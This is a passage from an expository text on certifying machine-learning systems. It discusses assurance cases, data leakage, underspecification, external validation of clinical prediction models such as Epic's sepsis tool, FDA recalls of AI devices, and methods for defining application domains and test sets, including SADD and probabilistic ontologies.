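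The format also encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, because the writer of a safety case starts from the conclusion that the system is safe and then collects support for it. TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors found a similar habit in how developers inspect models. Some concentrated on cases that met their expectations, or ignored systematic faults in unusual cases because the overall score seemed good enough. Although these findings are about model inspection, a developer with the same habit could easily write a one-sided safety case.

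Supporters can reply that weak evidence is even harder to spot in a loose collection of documents. If the access policy were just one of 300 files, nobody would have stated what it was supposed to prove. In an assurance case, a critic can compare the claim with the policy and ask for the access log. AMLAS also requires authors to state their assumptions, trade-offs and uncertainties. This reply is convincing only if somebody competent reads the case critically, which an audit for completeness does not ensure.

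Separating the roles helps reduce confirmation bias. Hawkins and colleagues want the people who collect verification data to look for realistic ways to make the model fail. The greater the danger, the more independent of the developers they want these people to be, up to working in a separate organisation if necessary. A certifier could also ask an outsider to fill in the "What would defeat it" column. Hawkins and colleagues offer patterns and examples for this work, but no experiment comparing how many faults reviewers find with and without an assurance case.

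If the company fixes a threshold in advance, that also limits how far a well-written argument can make up for poor test results. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* points out that one counterexample can refute a claim about how a system always behaves, whereas no finite number of successful tests can prove it. A claim about a rate is different, because one missed nut does not refute a limit of 1 per cent. But if the detector misses 40 nuts in 1,000, the claim fails however carefully the developers worked.

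The certifier can also use a new test to check the records. Suppose the certifier draws 200 fresh mouldy nuts from the factory's deliveries, runs them along line 2 and finds that the detector misses ten. If the true miss rate were 1 per cent, a result this bad would be extremely unlikely. The certifier would then have good reason to suspect an error in the file, perhaps in the sampling log, the access records or the release record. A good result would be less conclusive, because inspectors who overlook grey mould on dark nuts would leave those nuts out of the new sample too.

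## Whether a good process leads to a system that works

Anyone who relies on process evidence assumes that careful work makes a good system more likely. A certifier also needs to know how much more likely, and whether good records add useful evidence when the system has already tested well. Most of the evidence on these questions comes from medicine, where researchers have tested hundreds of published prediction models on new patients. A smaller case shows how hard it is to tell what an assessment has achieved.

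### An emotion recogniser before and after its assessment

Autischer and colleagues assessed their emotion recogniser against the Fraunhofer catalogue, improved it and assessed it again. The first version sorted faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise. Its documented accuracy was about 54 per cent, roughly twice the accuracy of random guessing among four labels. When the researchers tested it more closely, they found that its average confidence, the probability it gave to the label it chose, was only 27 per cent.

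They also measured entropy, which shows how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible labels:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here *pᵢ* is the probability of label *i*. With four labels, entropy reaches its maximum of ln 4, or 1.386, when each label gets 25 per cent. The recogniser's entropy was 1.38, so it gave all four emotions almost the same probability for a typical face. Autischer and colleagues concluded that the model was not dependable and that the accuracy figure had hidden this.

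The network's design suggests a less alarming explanation. The first version was trained with a cosine loss, which depends on the relative sizes of the four outputs but not on their overall scale. Its last layer only replaces negative numbers with zero, so somebody has to convert the outputs into probabilities afterwards, usually with a formula called softmax. Suppose the network outputs 0.1 for fear and 0 for the other emotions. Softmax turns this into 27 per cent for fear and about 24 per cent for each of the others. If all the outputs were 50 times larger, the confidence in fear would be 98 per cent, but the chosen label and the cosine loss would not change.

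The low confidence may therefore reflect the scale of the outputs rather than guesswork. That would still be a problem for anyone who used the confidence figures, for instance to ignore doubtful readings, but it would not lower the model's accuracy of 54 per cent.

For the second version, the researchers enlarged the network from about 1,700 parameters to more than 300,000, added another collection of photographs and switched from cosine loss to cross-entropy. Accuracy rose to 68.19 per cent and average confidence to 78.7 per cent. Autischer and colleagues count the higher confidence as an improvement in reliability, but an assessor relying on the confidence figures would want them to match the accuracy. If both figures cover the same faces, the new model is overconfident by about ten percentage points.

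The new model passed because its overall accuracy exceeded a threshold of 60 per cent. Its accuracy for people over 70 was only 45.61 per cent, lower than the old model's overall accuracy. The researchers could not find more photographs of elderly people, and reasoned that elderly people were not the main audience for the art installation. They add that the problem would have to be solved before the model could be certified for other uses. Making an exception may be reasonable for an art exhibition, but the people who made it had also built the model. They acknowledge that an independent assessment would have provided additional validation.

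The catalogue clearly helped, because it required data on age, and without those data nobody would have discovered how poorly the model works for elderly people. It is much less certain that the catalogue led to a more accurate model. The researchers changed the network, the loss and the data together, and they measured the two versions on different collections of photographs. No second team tried to improve the old model without the catalogue, and a network with 300,000 adjustable numbers might well have beaten one with 1,700 anyway.

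### How leakage gets past good records

Autischer and colleagues expanded their 23,630 photographs to almost 260,000 by adding rotated, darkened, blurred and partly covered versions. Developers who do this must split the photographs into training and test sets before they make the copies. Otherwise, a model may train on a darkened picture of somebody's face and then be tested on a blurred version of the same picture. This would be data leakage, in which information reaches the model or its developers and makes test results look better than performance in use.

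CheXNet, a model that Stanford researchers released in 2017 to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, is a well-known example. Its dataset held about 112,000 X-rays of 31,000 patients, so many patients appeared several times. In the first version of their paper, the researchers described splitting the X-rays at random. X-rays of the same patient could therefore fall on both sides of the split, and the network could have learned to recognise a patient's anatomy along with the diagnosis. After an outside reader raised the problem, the researchers split the data again by patient. The overlap alone does not show how much it raised the model's measured performance.

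An auditor would have found the fault quickly by asking whether the Stanford researchers had split the data by X-ray or by patient, but would have missed it by checking only that they had kept a separate set of images. The outside reader found it using only the published description of the split, which is process evidence. It could not be detected from the accuracy figure.

*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) collects cases of leakage that researchers had already found in scientific work, covering roughly 300 affected papers in 17 fields. Because it includes only errors that somebody had noticed, this number does not show how common leakage is. The paper also distinguishes leakage from problems with computational reproducibility, the ability to get the same results from the original code and data. A leaked result can be reproducible in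 this sense, because anyone who reruns the code on the same badly divided data will get the same inflated score. Version control and reproducible training, which EASA asks of its applicants, help an investigator find a leak but do not prevent one.

Leakage has not gone away since then. Schweighofer and colleagues still named it in 2025 among the common pitfalls in TÜV AUSTRIA's audits.

### Identical records and equal scores, but different models

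Even without leakage, two models with the same development history and the same test score can behave differently in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, called this underspecification, because the training data and the test score do not determine which of many possible models the developers get.

Suppose the hazelnut factory trains its mould detector twice with the same code, photographs and settings, and changes only the starting values. Both detectors mislabel 3 per cent of the test nuts, but one relies mainly on the mould's texture and the other on its colour. When the factory replaces its lamps, the second detector starts to pass mouldy nuts because they look yellower. Nobody could have predicted this from the development records, which differ only in one random number. The ordinary test could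 not have revealed it either, because all the test photographs showed nuts under the old lamps.

D'Amour and colleagues found this pattern in several fields, including medical imaging. They trained models to grade eye photographs for diabetic damage, varying only the random starting conditions. The models had similar scores on the usual test, but their scores differed more on photographs from a type of camera not used for the training data.

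This is a serious objection to certifying a procedure and then accepting whatever models it produces. A company with an approved procedure could retrain its detector, get the same test score and release a model that fails under new lamps. The certifier would therefore need to approve the particular weights the company releases.

It also counts against testing on data held back from the original collection, as most developers do. The objection to testing is weaker if the test covers the conditions the system will meet. If the factory had photographed test nuts under both sets of lamps, the two detectors would have received different scores. The factory would have had to think of the lamps beforehand, perhaps because somebody who knew the sorting hall had reviewed the plan. Developers can also train several versions and test them while varying the light, the camera and the variety of nut. If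 the versions agree on ordinary nuts but disagree under yellow light, the training data do not determine how the detector should treat colour.

### What careful methods predicted in medicine

If rigorous development leads to better systems, models from well-conducted studies should perform better on new patients. In *Large-scale validation of the prediction model risk of bias assessment Tool (PROBAST)*, Venema, Wessler and colleagues (2021) tested a similar claim on models that predict cardiovascular disease or its consequences.

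PROBAST is a checklist of 20 questions about how researchers chose patients, defined predictors and outcomes, and analysed the data. Assessors work from the published description of the study, so the rating is process evidence. Venema and colleagues shortened the list to six questions, including whether enough patients had the outcome, how the researchers handled missing data and whether they corrected for overfitting. Overfitting is when a model fits peculiarities of the data used to develop it. One bad answer was enough for a rating of high risk of bias.

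They applied the short list to 556 models and rated 527 of them, or 95 per cent, as high risk. Only 20 were low risk. They then compared each model's performance on the data it came from with its performance in later tests on other patients. The measure was the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to one who does not. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Venema and colleagues calculated the change relative to the part of the score above a coin toss:

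change = (AUC on new patients − AUC in development) / (AUC in development − 0.5)

A model whose score falls from 0.70 to 0.60 has lost half its ability to tell patients apart, because a score of 0.50 is no better than chance. The median loss was 11.7 per cent for high-risk models and 0.9 per cent for low-risk ones. With these losses, a model that scored 0.80 in development would score about 0.765 on new patients if it were high-risk and about 0.797 if it were low-risk.

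The difference remained after Venema and colleagues adjusted for other factors, such as how closely the new patients resembled the original ones. But results varied widely within the high-risk group, where a quarter of the tests showed a loss of a third or more and another quarter showed a gain of at least 2.6 per cent. The low-risk group had only 28 usable tests, compared with 1,113 for the high-risk models.

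A smaller drop doesn't necessarily mean a better model. Careless researchers often overestimate how well their model works, for example because they test it on the patients they used to build it, and an inflated score has further to fall. Retel Helmrich, Mikolić and colleagues (2022), in *Does poor methodological quality of prediction modeling studies translate to poor model* *performance?*, repeated the comparison for 18 models that predict recovery from brain injury, and also gave the scores before and after:

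| Risk of bias in development | Median AUC in development | Median AUC on new patients |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Unclear | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| High | 0.86 | 0.79 |

The high-risk models scored best in development, but their scores fell the most on new patients. On those patients, they scored almost the same as the low-risk models, and the models with unclear methods scored highest. Retel Helmrich and colleagues conclude that higher methodological quality goes with better performance on new patients. Their figures better support the narrower conclusion that careful researchers gave more accurate estimates of how well their models worked. The comparison is weak evidence for either conclusion, because the low-risk group consisted of four models from two publications, and outcomes may be easier to predict in some groups of patients than in others.

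If the certificate will rest on the developer's own test results, evidence of careful methods is a good reason to believe those results. An honest estimate from the developer matters much less if the certifier tests the model again on a fresh sample.

Assessors also have trouble agreeing on how rigorous the work was. Two reviewers in the cardiovascular study gave the same overall PROBAST rating in 90 per cent of cases, but nearly every model was rated high risk, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.33. *Systematic metareview of prediction studies demonstrates stable trends in bias*, which drew on 139 reviews, also reports low agreement between raters. If competent auditors can disagree about the same file, whether a system is certified depends partly on who audits it.

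Neither comparison directly tests certification for neural networks. The brain injury models are regression formulas, and the cardiovascular models were published between 1990 and 2015.

### A sepsis model in other people's hospitals

Epic, a company whose software holds hospital patients' records, released a model in 2018 to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites, but University of Michigan researchers measured 0.63 on 38,455 hospital stays (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021).

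The case compares two test results, Epic's and the researchers', rather than good paperwork with bad performance. The two groups had measured different things. One of the researchers said in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the company had defined sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. A hospital could have discovered this by asking how Epic had labelled its data.

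It could also have asked for the list of inputs. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version used antibiotics as a predictor, which may have contributed to the discrepancy. Doctors often order antibiotics because they suspect an infection, so a model that raises the risk after such an order can score well without giving the doctor new information. This resembles leakage, but a fresh random sample would not expose it, because the new patients' records would contain the same orders. To detect the problem, testers would have to score only the predictions made before a doctor acted, and they would know to do so only if they had looked at the inputs.

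By 2025, researchers had checked several of Epic's models. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* *Tools*, combined 22 studies covering more than 2.3 million patients. For five models there were at least two outside studies:

| What the model predicts | AUC reported by Epic | Combined AUC from outside studies |
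|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis, first version | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death, as a guide to end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Epic built all five systems, but while its figure for deterioration held up almost exactly, the one for missed appointments did not. A hospital that knew only how well Epic ran its development process could hardly have guessed which figures to trust.

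The averages also hide large differences between hospitals. In a single study of nine hospitals, the same sepsis model's scores ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. Patel and colleagues recommend that each hospital run a model silently on its own patients before letting it raise alarms. These trials would provide local functional evidence, and the recommendation applies however well the developer worked.

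In 2022 Epic released a second version, which uses a different type of model, addresses earlier concerns about the method and can be adjusted to each hospital's past patients. Wong and colleagues followed it through 227,091 visits and stays at four health systems that had made this adjustment. They measured AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The old version, running in the background on the same patients, scored 0.65 to 0.84 and did worse at every site. So correcting known faults in the method coincided with a better model and a more accurate claim about its performance. But Epic changed several things at once, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. The alerts might also have prompted doctors to order more of the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis, although sepsis rates stayed close to earlier levels.

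A model with a good AUC can still raise many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 per cent of the patients the new model flagged had sepsis. The AUC also depends on whether testers count hospital stays or individual predictions, which the model updates every 15 minutes. At Michigan, its AUC was 0.82 when the researchers judged each stay as a whole and 0.72 when they judged the individual predictions. Both figures can be correct, but the lower one is closer to the experience of a nurse who has to respond to each alert. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, many researchers nevertheless evaluate such models patient by patient.

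### Recalls of medical AI devices

Recalls allow a broader comparison between devices that companies had tested on patients or patient data and devices they had not. Most AI devices in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, which does not require new tests on people. According to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025), companies had reported clinical performance studies for only half of the approved devices at the time of approval, and 2 per cent of those studies involved randomised trials.

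In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 devices to US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records. Companies had recalled 60 of them, some several times. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of clearance. After adjusting for the type of company, the medical specialty and the period of clearance, Lee and colleagues estimated that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation as for devices with it (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

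Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined a similar set of 903 devices:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6 per cent) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8 per cent) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2 per cent) |

The raw difference is threefold, but part of it probably reflects the kind of product. Companies recalled 12.1 per cent of devices that combined software with hardware and only 2.1 per cent of stand-alone programs. After adjusting for this and other characteristics, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical device with no earlier safety reports had a 3.7 per cent chance of recall within a year if it had a clinical study, 4.9 per cent if it had none and 5.4 per cent if the information was missing. The ranges around these estimates overlap heavily.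 The adjusted risk for devices with missing information was 1.39 times that of devices with a study, but the interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are also compatible with no difference. The newer analysis therefore supports a strong effect less than the 2025 odds ratio does.

Both results concern the value of testing and provide little information about process evidence, except that a company's decision to run a clinical study may reflect how carefully it works in general. Ren and colleagues also recorded whether a company had reported a study from the design and training stage. Companies recalled one of the 91 devices with such a study and 42 of the 812 without. This difference is only weak support for process evidence, because there was just one recall among the devices with a study, and Ren and colleagues do not report such studies among the factors associated with recall after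 adjustment.

A recall is also a poor measure of failure. Some of the recalls that Lee and colleagues counted had physical or biochemical causes, which may have been unrelated to the learned model. A faulty program that few hospitals use may never attract a complaint. Publicly traded companies made about half the devices but accounted for 92 per cent of the recalls. This could mean that they rush products to market, as Lee and colleagues suggest, or that more people use their products and notice the faults. A well-run company may also recall more devices than a careless one because it looks for problems and acts on them, so a count of recalls would make its quality management look harmful.

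### A study that would answer the question

None of these studies compares systems from companies with a quality certificate to systems from companies without one. American rules generally require medical device makers to run a quality system, so the recall data contain no natural comparison group. The PROBAST studies come closest to linking rigour with results, but they mainly measure how far a system's performance falls short of what was claimed. They are not enough to show that a certified process reduces failures, or by how much.

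To test whether a good process leads to a system that works, researchers could ask many teams to build a detector for mould on nuts, using the same photographs and the same budget. They could choose half of the teams at random to work under an audited process such as LNE's. An independent laboratory would then test every detector on fresh nuts, nuts from the next harvest and nuts from another factory. It would record each detector's error rate and how far that rate differed from the team's own estimate.

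The study would need many teams. If error rates typically varied by two percentage points between teams and the process lowered them by one point on average, a standard calculation gives about 64 teams in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. With only five teams in each group, random differences between teams could easily hide the effect.

A cheaper alternative would be to follow real products. Certification bodies already audit companies, so two auditors could independently score each company's development records before seeing any test results. An outside laboratory would test the products, and investigators would then monitor them in the same way at every company for several years, counting failures per million decisions. Better companies may be more likely to apply for certification, so comparing each company with itself before and after certification would help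 isolate the effect of the process. Repeating the study with ordinary software would show whether process matters less when the function is learned.

In either study, a certifier would learn the most from comparing systems that had passed the same independent test with similar scores. If auditors who had read only the development records could pick out the systems that later failed, the records would contain information that the test had missed.

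## How to define the application domain and record the approximations

Before a laboratory can test a mould detector on fresh nuts, somebody must decide which nuts the detector has to work on. If the factory wants to know the error rate for the whole of next season and the laboratory tests a single October delivery, the result may be wrong for the season even if it is right for that delivery. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), written with aircraft, rail and car makers in mind, lists specifying the task and getting representative data among the seven main challenges of certification.

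### Why a procedure stands in for a formula

The domain of a fair die can be defined in one line, because each of the six faces has a probability of one sixth. But there are about 10^24,082 possible grey photographs of only 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades per pixel, and a formula for photographs of the belt would have to assign a probability to each. Almost all would have practically zero probability because they look like static. The probabilities of the rest would depend on the weather in the orchards, the age of the lamps and the way the nuts roll. Nessler and colleagues therefore settle for a written description of how to draw one sample at a time.

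Such a description is enough because testers can sample from a distribution they can't write down. Pollsters do this when they pick names at random from a register without knowing how opinions are distributed.

Small differences in the wording of the domain definition matter. Suppose the belt runs at half speed at night. If the testers pick a random hour and then a random nut from that hour, a night nut is twice as likely to be picked as a day nut. If they number all the nuts and pick numbers at random, every nut is equally likely to be picked. Mould may be harder to see at night, so the two procedures could give different error rates for the same detector.

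### The three parts of a SADD

The Stochastic Application Domain Definition, or SADD, divides the written description into three parts. Schweighofer and colleagues explain it using a system that detects paint scratches on metal parts. Machine A makes these parts at several places in Austria. Company B has such a machine and wants to know whether the system will work there.

The first part of the SADD describes how the inputs arise in practice and where the system may operate. In this case it would cover machine A and the Austrian sites. The second part lists technical requirements that people can control, such as the permitted sizes and colours of the parts, the resolution of the photographs and the camera settings. An engineer at company B who reads both parts can decide whether the system is applicable there. TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors have seen domain definitions that left out the recording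 set-up. Relying on such a definition, company B might buy a system that nobody had tried with a camera like its own.

The third part describes how to draw independent samples. Company B needs it to make sense of the advertised accuracy. Suppose 80 per cent of the parts are blue and 20 per cent are red, and the testers either draw parts at random from production or draw equal numbers of each colour:

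| Accuracy on blue parts | Accuracy on red parts | Result with a random sample | Result with equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 80% | 50% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 100% | 60% | 92% | 80% |

A system can score 80 per cent on a random sample while failing on every red part. If the sample has equal numbers of red and blue parts, a system that scores 80 per cent must get at least 60 per cent of the red parts right, even if it is perfect on the blue ones. But the test score is then no longer the share of correct decisions in production, which would be 92 per cent for the system in the last row. Schweighofer and colleagues don't prefer one strategy in general. Equal numbers give a rare colour a lot of influence on the result, which may be undesirable, especially if there are many colours.

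The most useful figures for a buyer are the accuracy for each colour and the share of each colour used to calculate the overall accuracy. If half of company B's parts are red, the system in the first row will be right only 50 per cent of the time there, although its provider could truthfully advertise 80 per cent. An engineer with the separate figures could quickly calculate this.

### What makes a test set representative

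Schweighofer and colleagues would interpret "representative" in Article 10 of the AI Act as requiring independent random samples drawn according to the SADD. On this interpretation, representativeness depends on how the data were sampled, so inspecting the finished dataset cannot establish it.

Counting the parts in a sample can't confirm that the sample was drawn properly. If 80% of metal parts are blue, a random sample of 100 will often contain anywhere from 72 to 88 blue ones, so an auditor who compared only the counts might prefer a hand-picked set with exactly 80. Counting is still useful for finding mistakes, since 50 blue parts in 100 would be strong evidence that something had gone wrong with the draw.

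Practical constraints often rule out a simple random sample. In stratified sampling, testers divide the population into groups, such as colours, and draw from each. In cluster sampling, they pick a few groups at random, for instance five production days, and test parts only from those. In multistage sampling, they draw some sites, then some days at each site, then some parts from each day. All of these methods can give an unbiased estimate if the testers use the right calculation for the method, but the uncertainty of the estimate differs. A thousand parts from five days may contain much less information than a thousand parts from all over the year, because a dirty lens on one of those days would affect 200 photographs. Schweighofer and colleagues warn that getting this uncertainty wrong may make the results of a statistical test meaningless.

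### Whether the average informed user can settle a dispute

The SADD is written in words, so its readers have to interpret it. Schweighofer and colleagues accept that interpretations will differ slightly, and take the "average informed user" as the standard. The true application domain is the combination of what reasonably informed users understand the text to mean. This standard is modelled on product liability law, where courts ask what a hypothetical average consumer would expect from a label or an advertisement. The account is adapted from a paper on domain definitions by Simon Schmid, Alexander Aufreiter and Bernhard Nessler in *Austrian Symposium on AI, Robotics, and Vision (AIRoV) Proceedings* (Nessler, Piater and Roth, 2025).

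The standard works well against unusual readings of a term. If the provider of the scratch detector claimed after a failure that "metal parts" had never included aluminium, nearly every engineer in the trade would disagree, and the provider would lose the dispute.

Combining people's readings of a domain definition is much less helpful when informed people are evenly split. Suppose the system fails at company B because paint dust has settled on the lens. Half of the informed engineers think a dusty lens is part of normal operation in a paint shop, and the other half think the image quality requirement excludes it. Combining their readings gives a domain in which dusty photographs have half their usual weight. No engineer holds that view, and it doesn't settle whether the provider broke its promise. Courts decide such cases by picking one reading, usually after the damage has occurred.

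It is also unclear who counts as informed. The provider's engineers know which photographs the system handles poorly and may come to read the text with those in mind, while somebody in company B's purchasing department may not know that lenses get dusty.

A certifier could find out in advance how serious the disagreement is. Ten engineers with no stake in the product could each read the SADD and mark 100 borderline photographs as inside or outside the domain. If nine of them agree about a photograph, their answer can stand for that of the average informed user. If they split five to five, the SADD should be revised before anybody tests the system. Schweighofer and colleagues assert that readers differ only slightly, but they report no such measurement, though it would take little effort.

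Ten engineers may agree completely on which photographs belong to the domain, including those taken through dusty lenses, and still disagree about how common dusty lenses are. They don't need to settle this if the testers can sample at random from real production, because the sample will include dusty lenses about as often as they occur there. If the product isn't in use yet, someone has to estimate how often they will occur.

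### What an operational design domain leaves out

Engineers in driving, rail and aviation start with a taxonomy, an ordered list of conditions, and use it to write the operational design domain (ODD). One common scheme for driving has six layers: the road, the structures beside it, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, the environment, and digital information. Going through the layers in order makes engineers less likely to overlook a condition such as roadworks.

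Aviation researchers have been building similar tools. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) presents a taxonomy for the operational domain and a special language for defining it. Werner and colleagues divide the whole system's functions among its parts before deriving the ODD of the learned component. *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High Risk AI Based Systems* extends the ODD from driving to the systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk.

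An engineer can use a list of permitted conditions to decide whether a heavy shower at dusk lies inside the ODD, but not to work out how often such showers occur. *Approach for Argumenting Safety on Basis of an Operational Design Domain* (2024) calls the ODD a "representative model of the real world", but a list of ranges without frequencies isn't representative in the statistical sense. Two teams could both comply with the same ODD and still publish different failure rates for the same braking system if one tested mostly in sunshine and the other mostly in rain.

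### Two testers, three accuracies

Hans-Werner Wiesbrock, of the Berlin company ITPower Solutions, has a neat example of this in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*. A program distinguishes dogs from cats, and its provider promises German customers an accuracy of 90 per cent. It recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. One experienced tester tries it on 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports 94 per cent. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86 per cent. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy on a random German picture should be

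4/7 × 95% + 3/7 × 85% = 90.7%

Both testers could have got this result by calculating the accuracy for each animal and weighting the two figures by the real shares. This is called reweighting, and it can correct many existing tests. The first tester's reweighted accuracy would be less precise than one from a random sample of the same size, because the figure for dogs comes from only 100 pictures and now counts for three sevenths of the result. The typical random error would be about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for the random sample. Reweighting would not work for a tester who had photographed only cats, because there would be no accuracy figure for dogs.

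The true figure of 90.7 per cent is open to question because Wiesbrock assumes that the ratio of cats to dogs in photographs is the same as in the country. Many cats spend the day indoors while dogs go for walks, so the photographs the program receives may show a different mix of animals from the census. A camera in a park may photograph nine dogs for every cat, and for its owner the second tester's 86 per cent would be correct.

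### How a probabilistic ontology works

A railway line needs far more probabilities than the two needed for two kinds of animal, and Wiesbrock proposes a way to produce them without writing each one down. It begins with an ontology, a formal description of the things that can occur in a domain, their properties and the relations between them. For trains this would include tracks, signals, crossings, weather and vehicles. Each property is divided into a few classes, so temperature might range from "very cold" to "hot". Every real situation then falls into exactly one combination of classes, and each combination can serve as an abstract test case. Wiesbrock assigns a probability to every combination and calls the result a probabilistically extended ontology, or PEON.

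The modeller enters only how often each class occurs by itself, and a rule for each important dependency. Suppose it snows on 5 per cent of days, and 60 per cent of days are warm. If snow and warmth were independent, 3 per cent of days would have both. The modeller adds the rule that it never snows on warm days, and the algorithm moves all the snow to the cold ones:

| | Snow | No snow |
|---|---|---|
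| Cold | 5% | 35% |
| Warm | 0% | 60% |

The overall shares of snowy and warm days remain the same. The modeller can specify looser relations in a similar way, for example by drawing a curve for temperature over the day that peaks around noon. The algorithm then looks for probabilities that stay as close to the curve as the overall shares allow. A further setting adds scatter, since some afternoons are colder than some mornings.

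The program uses all this to build a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities from which it can draw test cases. One case might be "high-speed line, five sections, snow, fast train". The program then picks concrete values, such as 87 km/h from the range of 50 to 150 km/h that the modeller has called "fast". A simulator can turn the result into images. In the AI-LOK research project, a rudimentary PEON supplied cases for testing an object detector for trains.

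The gain over a written SADD is considerable when nobody can draw samples from real operation. For ten properties with five classes each, a modeller enters only 50 frequencies and the dependencies instead of almost ten million probabilities. If somebody later splits "rain" into light and heavy, the algorithm recalculates the rest. The assumptions are also explicit, so a customer or an auditor can object to a particular number. With a SADD alone, two readers might assume different amounts of fog without ever noticing.

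A PEON also makes it easy to state requirements for part of a domain. Wiesbrock imagines a train that may miss at most one person in 100 million. If it misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion and one dark-skinned person in 50 million, and the two groups are equally common, it roughly meets the limit on average, but it misses dark-skinned people at twice the allowed rate. As with the red metal parts, the remedy is to test each group separately. A PEON can generate the right mix of weather, tracks and speeds for each group.

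### Where the probabilities come from

The results of the formal analysis are only as reliable as the numbers put into it, and in the railway example those numbers vary widely in quality.

| Quantity | Where the probabilities come from |
|---|---|
| Wind speed | Meteorological tables, fitted with a standard curve |
| Season | A quarter each, treating the seasons as equally long |
| Type of railway line | Railway institutes |
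| Number of sections in a stretch of track | Assumption that three to seven are equally likely |
| Position of signals along the track | Assumption that all distances are equally likely |
| Drivers slowing down near a crossing | Left out |

Wiesbrock presents the railway as a demonstration and is candid about the simplifications. A certifier should still be wary of them, because the algorithm produces a complete table of probabilities that looks equally precise whether the inputs were measured or guessed.

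Dependencies between conditions are the weakest point, because weather services publish how often fog occurs much more readily than how often it occurs at dawn on a regional line. Suppose there is fog 5 per cent of the time and dawn is 10 per cent of the day. If the modeller treats the two as independent, foggy dawns make up 0.5 per cent of the test cases. If 60 per cent of the fog actually comes at dawn, they should make up 3 per cent, six times as many. A detector that does badly in fog at dawn would then pass a test based on the independence assumption far too easily.

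It is also unclear how finely to divide the domain. Wiesbrock would continue until the system is about equally likely to fail on any two cases in the same class, but concedes that hardly anyone has the resources to do this systematically. Wiesbrock therefore advises modelling as finely as possible, on the grounds that any approximation of the population is better than none. But a wrong approximation can be worse than none. In the pet example, a tester who knew nothing about Germany and weighted dogs and cats equally would report 90 per cent, which is nearly right, while one who wrongly believed that there were nine dogs to every cat would reweight carefully and report 86 per cent.

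The evidence for the method is limited so far. Wiesbrock reports that even rough statistical models did significantly better than choosing combinations without regard to frequency, in earlier experiments on a simple example. The method still needs a thorough trial on a real system that compares it with conventional methods.

A SADD and a PEON can be used together. If testers have access to real operation, they can sample from it at random and avoid most of the guesswork. A PEON is more useful before the product exists, for very rare conditions, and for reweighting completed tests.

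### From the intended domain to the test set

Whichever method they use, testers approximate several times before they have a test set. They begin with the intended domain, meaning everything the system will have to deal with, and write a definition that covers most of it. They then look for a population they can sample and draw a limited number of cases from it. Each step may leave out parts of the domain or change their weight. An auditor who sees only the definition and the final score can't tell how much was left out or reweighted.

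A short record of each step solves most of these problems. It should state what the testers left out or changed, why, and in which direction this probably shifts the result. It should also identify synthetic data, describe any correction, such as reweighting, and give the date of the decision and the name of the person who made it. The name matters because a developer who excludes "unsuitable" photographs has an interest in the outcome. The date matters because somebody who drops 20 cases before the test may have a good reason, but somebody who drops them afterwards may be doing so because the system got them wrong.

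Suppose the hazelnut factory wants to show that its detector misses at most 1 per cent of the mouldy nuts it will meet this season. A laboratory tests it in December on 1,000 mouldy nuts. The record could look like this:

| Step | Left out or changed | Reason | Likely effect on the measured miss rate | What the testers did about it | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended domain to written definition | Nuts bought at short notice, about 5% of all mouldy nuts | Nobody knows the sellers in advance | Too low, because some varieties may be unfamiliar | Stated the exclusion in the report | Factory's quality manager |
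| Written definition to available nuts | Deliveries from January to March | The test took place in December | Unknown; longer storage may bring other moulds | Planned a second test for February | Certifier |
| Available nuts to test set | Half of the test nuts are dark, compared with 10% of the mouldy nuts delivered | Dark nuts are difficult, and a random sample would contain few | Too high | Reweighted the result | Laboratory's statistician |
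| Available nuts to test set | 20 dark nuts | The inspectors disagreed about whether they were mouldy | Too low, because these are probably hard cases | Calculated a second result with all 20 as misses | Head of the laboratory |
| Available nuts to test set | 40 extra nuts of a rare variety, with mould grown in the laboratory | Only six naturally mouldy ones turned up | Too low, because the grown mould is thick and easy to see | Reported them separately and left them out of the main result | Certifier |

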